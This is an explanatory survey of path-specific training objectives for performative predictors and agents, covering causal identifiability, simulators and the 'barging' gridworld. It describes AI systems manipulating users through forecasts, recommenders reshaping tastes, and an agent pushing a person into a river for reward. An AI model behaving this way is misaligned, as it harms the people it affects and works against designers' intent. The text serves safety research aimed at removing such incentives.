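# Training predictors on path-specific objectives in practice

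## What does a path-specific objective ask of a predictor?

A path-specific objective is a rule for scoring a forecasting system that leaves out part of the system's effect on the world. Such rules are needed in performative prediction, the machine-learning term for prediction in which publishing the forecast changes the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the concern to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would move the economy and so invalidate itself. Today a video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip, puts it at the top of the page and gets the click. A traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, so drivers take it and it fills up. Sometimes the influence is intended. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes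 American school districts that predict each student's chance of graduating so that staff can help those at risk. When that help leads a student to graduate, a prediction that the student wouldn't graduate looks wrong.

If training rewards a predictor for accurate published forecasts, the predictor can improve its score by learning more about the world or by publishing whatever forecast makes the world easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the first learning and the second steering. A path-specific objective is meant to reward only the learning.

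Much of the interest in path-specific objectives comes from AI safety, particularly work on oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume the worst case, an oracle of arbitrary intelligence, and look for a design under which it gains nothing by manipulating its users through its answers. The danger does not require arbitrary intelligence, however. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that when several different forecasts would each come true if published, even a purely predictive system would in effect be choosing which one to make come true.

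### The graph and the two losses

The causal model has five variables. The features X are whatever the system knows beforehand, and the forecast p is the probability it gives to some event. B is the readers' reaction, Y is the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), and the score compares p with Y. Arrows run from X to both p and Y, because the conditions that the system observes also affect the event. Arrows also run from p to B, from B to Y, and from both p and Y to the score. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) uses a more compact form without a separate variable for the reaction, in which the probability of the event depends on the features and the prediction.

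The forecast affects the score directly, because the score compares the forecast with the outcome, and indirectly, because readers respond to the forecast and change the outcome. The path through the readers is the cut path, whose effect the objective ignores.

Why it needs cutting becomes clear from the way forecasters normally get scored. A proper scoring rule is one under which a forecaster who believes that the event has probability q gets the best expected score by reporting q. Squared error, (p − Y)², is the standard example. If the event has probability q, the expected loss comes to

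(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the forecaster's inaccuracy, which is zero when p = q. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and the forecaster can't change it if q is fixed. But once readers respond to the forecast, q becomes a function f(p), and the expected loss becomes (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)). Both terms now depend on p, so a forecaster can score well by being accurate or by pushing the event towards certainty, and the rule no longer guarantees honesty.

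Removing the second possibility takes some notation for things that did not happen. An intervention, written do(p = 0.6), means that somebody sets the forecast to 0.6 by hand, whatever the features say, and lets the rest of the world run. That differs from looking up the days on which the forecast happened to be 0.6. On those days the features probably contained bad news, and the event would have been likelier whatever anybody published. The potential outcome Y_p is the value that Y would take under such an intervention. With it the two objectives fit on two lines:

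- ordinary loss: E[ℓ(p, Y_p)]
- path-specific loss: E[ℓ(p, Y_default)]

Here ℓ is the loss, such as squared error, and E is the average over everything uncertain. The default output is a reference forecast that the designer fixes in advance, usually "no forecast published". In the ordinary loss, p is both the forecast being scored and a cause of the outcome it is scored against. The path-specific loss keeps only the first role. Because nothing the system publishes can change Y_default, a proper scoring rule works as intended again. The best answer for any given features is the probability that the event would have had under the default output.

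The general idea comes from Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001), which starts from cases where one wants to know the effect of a decision along only some causal paths. For example, a firm deciding whether to hide a decision from a competitor needs to know the decision's effect without the competitor's response. Pearl selects the paths of interest, leaves their arrows unchanged, and has every other arrow carry the value its source would have had under a reference action. The total effect in this altered model is the path-specific effect.

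Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turned the recipe into a training objective. They consider agents that act over many steps in a world with "delicate" parts, such as users' preferences, which the designer does not want the agent to use as a means to a better score. Their objective computes the return from the agent's actual action but gives the delicate state the values it would have taken under the default action. They prove that an agent trained to the optimum of this objective has no control incentive over the delicate state, meaning it gains nothing by influencing it. This is because a control incentive requires a directed path in the graph from the action through the delicate state to the reward, and using the default values removes that path.

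For a forecaster whose only influence is through its readers, the formula reduces to Y_default above, but in other settings it may not. For example, Farquhar and colleagues' test case is a content recommender that is allowed to build its users' loyalty through good service, an open path, but gets no credit for reshaping their tastes.

### One alarm, three answers

A toy example makes the differences concrete. A service publishes an alarm forecast p for some event, say a fuel shortage. Readers panic with probability p. Without panic the event has probability 0.2, and with panic it has probability 0.7. The rate at which the event happens after a published p is therefore

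f(p) = 0.2(1 − p) + 0.7p = 0.2 + 0.5p.

This is one member of a family that Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use in their simulations, straight-line response functions with a given slope (here 0.5). Under squared error the expected loss of publishing p is

(0.2 + 0.5p)(1 − p)² + (0.8 − 0.5p)p² = 0.2 + 0.1p.

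The higher powers of p cancel, leaving a loss that rises linearly with p and is lowest at p = 0. This forecast is the performative optimum, meaning it has the best expected score when its own effect on the event is included. It is also false, because the event still happens one time in five when the service gives it a probability of zero.

In the ordinary sense, an honest forecast would be a fixed point, meaning that it is accurate after it has influenced the outcome. If publishing a forecast p makes the event's probability 0.2 + 0.5p, then solving p = 0.2 + 0.5p gives p = 0.4, and the event happens 40% of the time when that forecast is published.

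The path-specific objective uses "no forecast published" as the default output. With no forecast, nobody panics and the event has probability 0.2, so the path-specific loss is (p − 0.2)² + 0.16, which is smallest at p = 0.2.

| Forecast | Event rate after publishing it | Ordinary expected loss | Path-specific expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (performative optimum) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 (path-specific answer) | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
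| 0.4 (fixed point) | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

The only accurate forecast in the table, 0.4, has the highest ordinary loss, which is the sum of an inaccuracy term and an unpredictability term. At 0.4 the inaccuracy term is 0, but the event is hard to predict, so the unpredictability term is 0.24. A forecast of 0 has an inaccuracy term of 0.04, but it keeps everyone calm, which lowers the unpredictability term to 0.16. The service therefore reduces its total loss from 0.24 to 0.20 by steering the event instead of forecasting it accurately.

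Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's split between learning and steering carries over as well, with the no-forecast world as the baseline:

0.2 + 0.1p = [(p − 0.2)² + 0.16] + [0.5p − p²].

The first bracket is the path-specific loss. The second is the change in loss from moving the outcome, and the path-specific objective omits this term.

The scoring rule does not inherently favour forecasts that calm people down. If the probability of catastrophe is instead 0.3 without panic and 0.9 with it, the expected loss becomes 0.3 − 0.2p², which is lowest at p = 1. The best-scoring forecast is then that catastrophe is certain, and the panic it sets off raises the chance of catastrophe to 0.9. The path-specific answer in this version is 0.3. The ordinary loss rewards predictability, and the two probabilities determine whether that brings fewer disasters or more.

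The gap between optimum and fixed point occurs beyond this example. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for response functions drawn at random from a broad, smooth class, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts of outright certainty. For a slope of 0.5 and squared error, they show that the optimal forecast can miss the true rate by at most 0.25; the alarm's forecast misses by 0.2. In 948 random linear worlds with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the optimal forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10. These are toy worlds, so the figures are weak evidence of how large the error would be in a real deployment.

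### An answer about a different world

A path-specific answer gives the probability that the event would have happened if the service had published nothing, which can differ from the probability once the answer is published. In the middle row of the table, the service publishes its path-specific answer of 0.2, some readers panic, and the event happens 30% of the time. The same thing happens in Armstrong and O'Rourke's worked example, where an oracle correctly predicts that a company would earn a profit of 6 if nobody saw the prediction, but investors see it and the company earns 7.8.

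Publishing a path-specific forecast can make it completely wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) describes a stylised Covid case in which policy makers impose social distancing exactly when the forecast probability of many infections exceeds one half, and distancing reliably prevents them. No published forecast can be right, so there is no fixed point. If the policy makers would do nothing without a forecast, the path-specific answer is 1, meaning that many infections are certain, but publishing it leads to distancing, which prevents them.

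That is what one would want from a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point about oracles: people who ask for a list of future risks hope the answers will be self-defeating. But for someone deciding how much fuel to stockpile the morning after the alarm goes out, the right number is 0.3, not 0.2. Which number a forecaster should supply depends on how readers intend to use it, and readers who confuse the two will make mistakes.

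The influence also remains. Compared with silence, publishing 0.2 raises the event rate from 20% to 30%. The objective doesn't prevent this; it only ensures that training gave the system no reason to bring it about. Farquhar and colleagues say that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part of the world is what they call stable, meaning that influence nobody aimed at is unlikely to do much harm. They regard proving stability as an open problem.

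The alternative to accepting these drawbacks is to aim for a fixed point, a prediction that is still accurate once published. But a fixed point may not exist, as in the Covid case, or there may be several. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that predicts the probability of a bank run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money based on the prediction, and publishing 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 would each prove accurate. The predictor has to select one of them, and an accuracy score is a poor guide to which is good for depositors. By contrast, a path-specific objective gives a single number once the designer has chosen a default output.

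*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a predictor that treats its own published output as an intervention. In the alarm case, it would answer "0.2 + 0.5q" when asked what happens if the service publishes q, and "0.2" when asked what happens if it publishes nothing. No answer needs to be a fixed point. The requirement that a published number agree with its own consequences applies only later, when separate, auditable code decides what to release. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) notes that the problem of multiple fixed points therefore arises in that outer code, not in the predictor.

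### The choice of default

The path-specific answer depends on the default output, because the default determines the outcome used in the score. If the alarm service's default were "publish 0.3, as usual", readers in the reference world would panic 30% of the time, and the path-specific answer would be the event's probability in that world, 0.35. Any published default d gives the answer 0.2 + 0.5d.

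Publishing no forecast can also affect how people react. In the toy example, silence has the same effect as a forecast of zero, since nobody panics in either case, but a real forecast of zero may reassure people who would otherwise worry. After ten years of daily bulletins, a missing one might start a panic. If readers panic one time in ten when no forecast appears, the path-specific answer rises from 0.2 to 0.25, because the objective holds the reaction at whatever it would have been under the default, which here is silence. Pearl calls this the natural version of the effect. The controlled version fixes the reaction at a value the analyst chooses, so fixing it at calm for everyone would still give 0.2.

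The default can also be the system's own behaviour. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (Taylor and Olah, 2016) defines a choice as optimal if it is the best response to the reactions that this same choice produces. For the alarm, this requires a forecast d that satisfies d = 0.2 + 0.5d, so d = 0.4. This fixed point is itself a path-specific answer, with the default equal to the answer. *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* proposes a separate, fixed reference distribution instead. A commenter on that note objects that a default far from the system's real behaviour yields beliefs of little relevance to real life, which is an argument for the self-consistent default. But the self-consistent default brings back the problem that a fixed point may not exist or may not be unique.

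### Why training on it is hard

Y_default is the outcome that would occur if nobody saw the forecast, a situation that usually does not arise. If the service publishes a forecast every morning, its records contain only outcomes that followed publication. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the problem as a twin network, two copies of the world side by side, with the forecast in one copy and the score in the other. The score is based on the outcome in the copy where nobody saw the forecast, but in practice only one of the two worlds occurs. Pearl describes the same obstacle in medicine, where measuring the natural effect of a treatment would require testing the same patients twice, with and without the treatment. Whether other data can substitute for the missing outcome depends on the causal structure.

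Ordinary training methods do not happen to find the path-specific answer, which is 0.2 here. Suppose the service starts at 0.2 and keeps refitting its forecast to the observed rate. The first rate is 0.3, so it publishes 0.3. The next rates are 0.35 and 0.375, and the forecast approaches the fixed point at 0.4. If the service instead tries many forecasts and keeps the one with the best average score, it ends at 0. More data of the same kind would not bring either procedure to 0.2.

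Four families of methods try to supply what is missing. With a simulator, the designer models the world under the default output and scores the forecast against the simulated outcome. Random withholding, proposed by Armstrong and O'Rourke, hides some forecasts from everyone and scores only those, so that the default world sometimes occurs. Reweighting gives each logged case from past deployments an importance weight, so that the log as a whole resembles one in which readers had reacted as they would to the default. Gradient blocking leaves the data unchanged and stops the training update from passing through the forecast's effect on the outcome. However, Treutlein and Hudson show in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that this leads to a fixed point, 0.4 for the alarm, rather than the no-forecast answer.

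## Which path-specific losses can data determine?

A quantity is identifiable from some kind of data if unlimited data of that kind, combined with the analyst's assumptions about the causal graph, would leave only one possible value for it. An analyst can show that a quantity is not identifiable by describing two worlds that produce the same data but give the quantity different values. If a service's records don't identify a path-specific loss, more records of the same kind won't identify it either, and any training method that still produces a value for it relies on an extra assumption.

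Experiments can settle more than logs of ordinary use, but some path-specific losses remain undetermined even after every experiment that anyone could run.

### Forecasts that act only through their readers

The alarm service is an easy case because hiding the forecast on randomly chosen mornings produces the outcome that its path-specific loss requires. Random selection makes those mornings a fair sample of all mornings, so the average score on them approaches the path-specific loss as their number grows. The designer doesn't need to know how readers respond to forecasts.

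This works because the service can separate the forecast's two uses, as a number in the scoring formula and as a message to readers. In a withheld episode, the service enters p in the formula and sends readers nothing. *Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) challenges the common belief that no experiment can sample from a counterfactual distribution, and studies which ones an experimenter can sample from. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) describes the capability involved, which is giving different mechanisms different versions of one input on the same occasion.

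Random assignment can also show whether predictions influence outcomes, and so whether a path-specific objective has any influence to remove. The test in *Actions Have Consequences* compares outcomes between groups that receive different predictions. The paper's simulations include settings with too few interventions to detect a real effect.

### What logs alone can settle

Many services have only logs, which may not determine how often the event would happen without a forecast. Suppose a service observes one feature x, always publishes p = x, and finds that the event then happens at rate x. Readers may ignore the forecast, so that the rate is x whatever the service publishes, or the rate could be 0.5x + 0.5p. Both cases produce the same log because p always equals x. But if publishing nothing has the same effect on readers as publishing p = 0, the rate without a forecast is x in the first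 case and 0.5x in the second.

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) prove in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that this problem is general. Their target is E[Y | X = x, do(p)], the average outcome for cases with features x if somebody sets the prediction to p. The log does not identify this quantity when the deployed predictor computes p from x without randomness and p affects the outcome. They also give three conditions under which a log that includes the predictions does identify it.

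Randomness in the predictions is one way to identify their effect. If the system adds noise, cases with the same features receive different predictions, and comparing their outcomes reveals the effect of the prediction. This requires overlap, meaning that for each x, the predictions of interest must have had some chance of appearing. Noise that a company adds for privacy may be enough, but deliberate randomisation is often unacceptable. In lending, it would mean assigning interest rates partly by chance, which Mendler-Dünner and her co-authors say regulation currently prevents.

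The effect may also be identifiable when the predictor is more complex than the direct relation between features and outcome. Suppose the outcome is αx + βp plus noise, and the system publishes p = γx² + ξx. Any curvature in the outcome must come through the prediction, so dividing the outcome's x² coefficient by γ gives β. If γ is zero, the outcome is linear in x apart from noise, and α and β cannot be estimated separately from the log. This method requires knowing that the direct relation is simple and that the two effects add.

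The remaining condition concerns predictions that take a few separate values, such as "high risk" and "low risk". People just above and just below the threshold between two values have almost the same features but different predictions, so a jump in outcomes at the threshold measures the prediction's effect. Away from the threshold, this estimate holds only if the features and the prediction affect the outcome additively.

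Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the approach on real census features with simulated outcomes. They trained an ordinary supervised model to predict the outcome from the features and the recorded prediction, then tested it on data generated under a different predictor. With 200,000 cases and a deterministic linear predictor, the model did worse with the prediction as an input than without it. The true outcome was a linear function of the features plus α times the prediction p, but the model learned (1 + α)p, which wrongly attributes the features' effect to the prediction. Adding even a little noise to the predictions, giving the predictor squared features, or rounding its outputs each fixed the problem. The researchers simulated outcomes that satisfied their assumptions, so the experiments show that the method works when those assumptions hold, but not how often they hold.

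Two of those assumptions are doubtful for public forecasts. The model assumes that a prediction affects only the person it concerns, but a traffic forecast shown to one driver changes other people's journeys. The model also covers only published predictions, whereas a path-specific objective usually takes publishing no forecast as its default, and a service that always publishes has no data on that case. If the alarm service has only ever published numbers between 0.3 and 0.5, estimating the no-forecast rate of 0.2 from its log requires assuming that the response stays linear down to a forecast of zero and that publishing no forecast has the same effect as publishing zero.

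If the log also records the readers' reaction, the designer must assume less. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* gives the graphical condition that the forecast has no remaining connection with the outcome once the readers' action is known. The alarm satisfies this condition because the event's probability depends only on whether readers panic. If the features include every common cause of panic and shortages, the designer can identify that probability from the log, both with and without panic. The designer then needs only the rate of panic under silence.

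Identifiability assumes unlimited data. With limited data, a model's error is harder to bound when its predictions strongly influence people. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, prove limits on how much a model's error in a population can exceed its error in the training sample when people react to its predictions. They apply the result to German employment records from 1975 to 2017, where a prediction of long-term unemployment can lead to a place in job training. The guarantee weakens as the predictions send more people to training.

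### When some influence is allowed

Some designers want to keep part of a system's influence. Suppose a school's system predicts that a student may not graduate. Staff see the prediction and arrange tutoring, but the student also sees it and may become discouraged. The designer wants to count the prediction's effect through tutoring and ignore its effect through discouragement.

Pearl's path-specific effect, in which cut arrows carry their default values, covers such cases. Formally, each variable is a function f of its direct causes and of background factors u that the model does not explain, and the altered model replaces every f with

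f(causes with open arrows, causes with cut arrows at their default values, u).

The default values come from the same situation u, so the definition combines what would happen to the same person under two different actions.

For the school, the altered outcome Y(p, M_default) is whether the student graduates when the prediction is p but morale M is what it would have been without a prediction. This is a nested counterfactual, a potential outcome that contains another potential outcome. The two come from different worlds, one where the prediction is issued and one where it isn't.

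Sometimes an experiment can still produce the combination. If tutoring doesn't affect morale, the school can show the prediction to the staff and hide it from the student. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops a theory that avoids statements about two worlds at once, so that future randomised trials can test its claims.

If the school cannot separate the two audiences, it has to combine results from different experiments, and that takes an assumption. Pearl's condition is that Y(p, m) is independent of M_default among students with the same recorded background w. In words, a student's morale without a prediction must give no further information about how that student would fare with the prediction set to p and morale set to m. Given this cross-world independence, the average outcome for background w is

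Σ_m E[Y(p, m) | w] · P(M_default = m | w),

and ordinary experiments can measure both factors. The condition holds automatically if the unexplained factors behind different variables are independent of each other. No experiment can check it directly, because each student either receives the prediction or doesn't.

### The recanting witness

Pearl left open which path-specific effects experiments can identify in general. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, answered with a test on the graph. Experiments cannot identify the effect of X on Y if there is a variable W, other than X itself, such that

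- an open path leads from X to W,
- an open path leads from W to Y, and
- a cut path also leads from W to Y.

They named W the recanting witness because it would have to respond to the new value of X along one path and to the default value along the other. If the graph contains no such variable and there are no hidden common causes, experiments identify the effect. Farquhar and colleagues restate the test with what appears to be a misplaced negation, making an effect unidentifiable when *no* such variable exists. But they then give a witness in their own graph as an example of the problem, which is consistent only with the original test.

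The alarm is easy because X is excluded. The forecast lies on both an open path and a cut path, but the service controls the forecast and can separate its uses. The readers' reaction lies only on the cut path.

Avin and colleagues illustrate the test with the HIV drug AZT, which can cause pneumonia and headaches. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics patients take for it. An analyst who wants to ignore only the effect of the antibiotics needs two values of pneumonia for the same patient, one with the drug and one without. Headaches affect survival only through the painkillers patients take for them, so experiments can identify the effect of AZT without the painkillers.

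### A recommender in two steps

A small recommender example illustrates the problem. On the first day, a site shows each user either its usual mix of clips or a new mix. V = 1 if the user comes back the next day, and V = 0 otherwise. Coming back exposes the user to more clips and shifts their taste T towards the site's most clickable topic, so T = V. At the end of the second day, the site records whether each user clicked. Users who stayed away never click, returning users with shifted taste always click, and returning users with unshifted taste would click half the time.

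The designer is happy for the site to earn return visits (V) but doesn't want to reward it for shifting tastes (T). The designer therefore keeps the direct path from V to the click (Y) and cuts the path through T, which makes V a recanting witness. The score of the new mix is the average of Y(V_new, T_usual). Because T_usual depends on V_usual, calculating the score requires knowing whether the same user would have come back under each mix.

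Suppose experiments show that 40% of users come back after the usual mix and 60% after the new one. In one possible world, everyone who would return after the usual mix would also return after the new one, along with another 20% of users. The new mix then scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. In another world, the two mixes bring back entirely different people, so nobody who returns after the new mix would have had a shifted taste by default, and the new mix scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The usual mix scores 0.4 in both worlds, so the path-specific objective favours the new mix in the first world and the usual mix in the second.

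No experiment can distinguish these worlds. Randomising the mixes gives return rates of 40% and 60% in both. Forcing users to return, or setting their tastes by hand, produces the same clicks in both. The worlds differ only in how V_usual and V_new are paired within each person, and nobody can show a user one mix on the first day and then rerun that day with the other. Showing a user both mixes in turn doesn't help, because the first visit may change the response to the second.

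The proof by Avin and colleagues has the same structure. They construct two models in which a variable equals 1 two-thirds of the time under one setting of its cause and one-third of the time under the other. When the cause changes from the first setting to the second, a third of the cases switch from 0 to 1 in one model and none do in the other.

Such witnesses are common once a system acts over several steps. In Farquhar and colleagues' general graph, the ordinary part of the world after the first step is a witness because it affects both later rewards and the delicate state. They note that only one-step effects avoid this problem. *Inference for Causal Path-Specific Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Repeated Treatments* (2026) gives a corresponding requirement for sequences of treatments, that an intermediate variable must have responded to the same treatment values wherever it appears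 in the nested formula.

### Bounds and extra assumptions

Experiments can still narrow the range of possible scores. Let q be the share of users who would return under both mixes. The new mix scores q + 0.5(0.6 − q) = 0.3 + 0.5q, and the return rates allow any q from 0 to 0.4, so the score lies between 0.3 and 0.5. A cautious designer could train on the lower bound, which here would mean keeping the usual mix. Better features would narrow the range further. If the site could predict exactly who returns after the usual mix, testing the new mix on those users would determine q.

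An assumption about individuals can reduce the range to a single number. If the new mix drives away nobody who would otherwise have returned, q is 0.4 and the score is 0.5. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026), which covers how to choose experiments that tighten such bounds, lists this kind of "no harm" condition among the assumptions that no trial can measure. If instead the two potential returns are independent, q is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and the score is 0.42. This independence assumption is stronger than Pearl's cross-world independence, because it links two versions of the same variable rather than different variables. It does not follow from the independence of background factors.

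The difficulty also disappears if the effects add. Avin and colleagues note that the effect can be identified in linear models despite a witness. If a return visit and a shifted taste each added a fixed amount to the score, the average score would depend only on the two return rates. In the recommender, the two interact because taste affects the score only for users who return.

A designer can instead change the objective. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes interventional effects, which replace a person's own default mediator with a random draw from the default population. For the recommender, each user would get a randomly drawn taste, which is shifted with probability 0.4. Experiments can then determine every term. They can also do so if the objective freezes everyone's taste at its unshifted starting value.

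| How the score sets taste | New mix | Usual mix |
|---|---|---|
| User's own default taste, q = 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| User's own default taste, q = 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| User's own default taste, q = 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Random draw from default tastes | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Taste frozen at its starting value | 0.30 | 0.20 |

None of these rules lets the site gain by shifting tastes. Farquhar and colleagues make the general point that even an inaccurate estimate removes the control incentive, as long as the imputed delicate state doesn't depend on anything the action causes. The lack of identifiability therefore leaves the main safety property intact, but it does affect which recommendations the training favours, as the third row shows.

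If the mix also shifts tastes directly on the first day, the designer could instead move the cut to that arrow and leave open the path from return visits to taste, so that V has its new-mix value throughout. Avin and colleagues show that every path-specific effect that experiments can identify is equivalent to one whose cuts all fall on arrows leaving X. With the cut moved, however, the site would gain from shifting tastes by bringing people back, which is part of what the designer wanted to prevent.

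Bai and colleagues make a similar choice in studying how prenatal care affects preterm birth through preeclampsia, a disorder of high blood pressure in pregnancy. Care can also lead women to stop smoking, and smoking affects both preeclampsia and preterm birth. Earlier analyses that mixed these paths suggested that care raised the risk of preterm birth through preeclampsia. Bai and colleagues hold smoking at the level it would have with adequate care, so smoking needs only one value. They also allow for hidden common causes, such as exposure to violence, if the data contain suitable proxies for them. They still assume cross-world independence after accounting for those hidden causes.

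With a known simulator, the designer can obtain the missing pair of values, V_usual and V_new, by running the same simulated user through both mixes with the same random numbers. If the simulator is the training environment, the answer is exact. If it stands in for real users, fitting it to experiments does not determine which V_usual goes with which V_new. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) describes the problem for simulated robots: two models can predict the same visible movements but infer different hidden friction or contact from the same run, and therefore predict different results had the robot acted differently. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) proposes separating the counterfactual assumption from the parts of a model that experiments can test, so that an analyst can change it without altering any experimental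 prediction. For the recommender, that would mean training with several values of q and checking whether the preferred mix changes.

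## How is the loss computed when a simulator is available?

A designer who has a program that simulates the world can produce the outcome under the default output as easily as the outcome under the published forecast. The program can also run the same simulated person through both. Computing a path-specific loss then takes two linked runs:

1. Draw all the random numbers that the simulated episode will use, and store them.
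2. Run the episode with the default output, for instance publishing no forecast.
3. Record the values that the delicate state takes during this run. For a forecaster, that means the readers' reaction.
4. Run the episode again from the same starting point, with the candidate output and the stored random numbers. Wherever the delicate state enters a calculation, use the recorded value.
5. Compute the loss or reward from this second run.
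6. Adjust the system to improve its score, then start again with fresh random numbers.

In the alarm service example, the simulator might draw 0.35 to determine whether readers panic and 0.45 to determine whether the shortage happens. Readers panic if the first number is below the published forecast. The shortage happens if the second number is below 0.2 when readers are calm, or below 0.7 when they panic. In an ordinary run, a candidate forecast of 0.6 sets off a panic, the shortage follows, and the squared error is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. In the default run nobody panics, so the second pass keeps readers calm. No shortage happens, and the squared error is (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36. Unlike the ordinary score, the path-specific score gives the service no credit for a shortage that its own forecast caused.

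Over many draws, the shortage happens in 20% of the second passes whatever the candidate is, so the average loss is (p − 0.2)² + 0.16, as before. If the service learns by gradient descent, the slope on each draw is 2(p − Y), which averages to zero at p = 0.2.

When the designer allows some of the system's influence, the second pass must keep that part and block the rest. In the two-step recommender, 40% of users return after the usual mix of clips and 60% after the new one, and returning shifts their taste. Suppose the simulator gives each user a number between 0 and 1, and the user returns if that number is below the return rate for the mix. A user with the number 0.5 stays away after the usual mix but returns after the new one. The second pass keeps the return visit, which the designer allows, but sets the user's taste to its unshifted value from the first pass. This user therefore clicks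 half the time instead of always. Averaged over all users, the new mix scores 0.5.

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) gives the procedure for any causal graph and uses it to construct decision rules that are fair along chosen causal paths. The program goes through the variables twice, causes before effects, and on the second pass it uses the stored values along every cut arrow. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a similar idea, in which the agent works out which action would be best in an altered model of the world, then performs that action in the real world.

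Decisions that play out over many steps need one more ingredient. When Farquhar and colleagues evaluate an action, they fill in the later actions with the policy that the agent currently expects to follow. The score of action a is then the average of

U(a, later policy, Z_default),

where U is the total reward and Z_default is the whole future course of the delicate state under the default action. Pearl's definition of a path-specific effect also subtracts the reward that the default action would have earned. That amount is the same for every candidate, so training can leave it out. The trained system need not observe the delicate state either, as long as the designer's program can read it.

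### What value to impose

Farquhar and colleagues give three ways to fill in the delicate state, which demand different amounts of knowledge about the world.

| Method | Value imposed on the delicate state | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | What it would become if a trusted default policy acted from now on | A simulator that can run the whole system under another policy |
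| State baseline | The output of a rule for how it usually evolves | Knowledge of its usual course |
| Fixed state | A recorded value, held constant | A state that can be recorded and changes little |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled and regard the other two as heuristics. Several earlier proposals are special cases. For example, learning a model of someone's preferences once and then freezing it amounts to using a fixed state.

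The three can give different values. For the alarm, a policy baseline of publishing nothing gives 0.2, and a state baseline under which readers panic one day in ten gives 0.25. If readers are already panicking this morning, fixing the state at its current value gives 0.7.

The imposed value must not depend on the action under evaluation. If the alarm's simulator imposed readers' reaction to the candidate forecast, the score would be the ordinary loss again, and a forecast of zero would score best. The dependence can also be indirect. If a recommender's state baseline predicts tastes from how often users visit, recommendations affect visits and visits affect the imposed tastes, so the recommender could again gain by steering those tastes. Farquhar and colleagues add that the imposed value should not depend on the current policy, because the standard proofs that training converges would otherwise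 not apply.

"Fixed state" is ambiguous. Farquhar and colleagues define it as the state at the moment of the decision, but they also suggest using the initial state, and do so in their recommender experiment. The longer training or deployment lasts, the more the two states differ. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes how using the initial state can go wrong, with the example of a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences at the outset and scores every later conversation by them. If the user starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will tend to encourage them, even if the user would have come to question them. The paper calls this reward lock-in.

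Unlike a path-specific objective, theirs freezes preferences only in the reward, so changed preferences can still affect what the user does next, and a system may gain from that. A path-specific simulation also uses the frozen preferences to determine the user's behaviour, so the system can't gain this way. The simulation doesn't prevent lock-in, though, because the score still favours whatever the user wanted at the start. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for people whose preferences change and found that each either risked unwelcome influence or was impractically cautious.

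Another objection is that some people want their tastes to change. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that causal analysis alone cannot separate welcome shifts from unwelcome ones, and that a designer has to learn what preferences users want to have. A path-specific score that excludes effects through users' tastes gives no credit for either kind of shift. That seems an acceptable limitation for a news feed, but it would make little sense for a system meant to teach people to enjoy poetry.

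### The barging task

Farquhar and colleagues first tried the method on a problem small enough to solve by hand. An agent's task is to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. If the agent takes the long route, it arrives late and gets a small reward. A person blocks the short route, but the agent can push them into a river. The person's position is the delicate state.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
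|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | Reward 0, person falls in the river | Nothing happens |

An agent trained on the ordinary reward pushes the person aside, takes the short way and earns 10. The path-specific agent is scored as if the person stayed on the path for the rest of the episode, so the short way earns nothing even if the agent pushes the person aside. This agent takes the long way and earns 1.

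A third agent follows the path-specific policy but has a 10% chance at each step of acting at random. It earns 1.43 on average. The extra 0.43 comes from times when it knocks the person into the river by chance and then takes the short way because that way is now open. To judge the three agents, Farquhar and colleagues use an "oracle" return that subtracts 11 for barging, a penalty that is not part of the training reward. The ordinary agent scores −1 on this measure, the path-specific agent 1 and the accident-prone agent 0.9.

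The gap between 1.43 and 0.9 implies that the third agent barges in about one run in twenty. Adapting helps, because its oracle return would have been about 0.5 if it had kept taking the long way after each accident. It can adapt only because the imposed position is updated to the person's current position at each decision. If the position were fixed at its initial value, the short way would always look worthless.

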